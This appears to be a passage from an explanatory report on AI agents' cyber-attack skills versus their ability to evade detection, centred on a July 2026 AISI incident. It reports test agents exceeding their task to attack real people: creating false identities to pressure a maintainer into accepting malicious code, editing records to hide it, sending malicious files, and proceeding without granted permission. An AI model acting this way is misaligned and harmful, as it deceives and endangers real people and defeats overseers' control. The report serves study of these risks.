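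AI could weaken the objection. By the same calculation, an agent that finishes in a day could be ten times as conspicuous and still have a 90% chance of avoiding detection. Speed helps less when the goal itself takes time, such as spying on someone's mail for a year. The Bybit thieves also had to wait two days after altering Safe's page for the exchange to make a transfer.

So far AI agents have improved more at attacking than at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's results on Zero Energy do not contradict this pattern, because nobody was watching for intruders there. Haigh said those results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

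Many organisations do not have such a team. Bangladesh Bank did not notice its intruders for about a year. The objection therefore applies mainly to organisations that watch their networks closely and can act at once.

### Agents that deceived people without being asked

All of this assumes that somebody tells the AI system to attack. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents it was testing had deceived real people without any such instruction. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

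In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code.

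The agent also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

This is the most direct evidence that one AI system can combine the two skills. The agent chose its targets, wrote the malicious code, invented the people who vouched for it and tried to cover its tracks. But its deception failed against someone whose job includes rejecting bad code. The agent also carelessly left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and some of them did. Account reuse had also exposed the Sony intruders.

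AISI thinks the agents were just trying to solve the challenge, and that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes deceived people even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought it necessary.

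AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The agent may have believed at times that they were part of the exercise. A person who receives a malicious file is in the same danger either way, but the answer would help predict how likely an agent is to do this outside a test.

GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly in a simulation, creating false identities and attacking open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without an answer. Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as OpenAI later acknowledged. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting attacks after the fact would not be enough.

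AISI's experience supports him. The agents were active from 25 July. The institute noticed them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It stopped every run within about an hour, because the agents were working on its own machines. If someone had been running an open-weight model on a rented server, AISI could not have switched it off.
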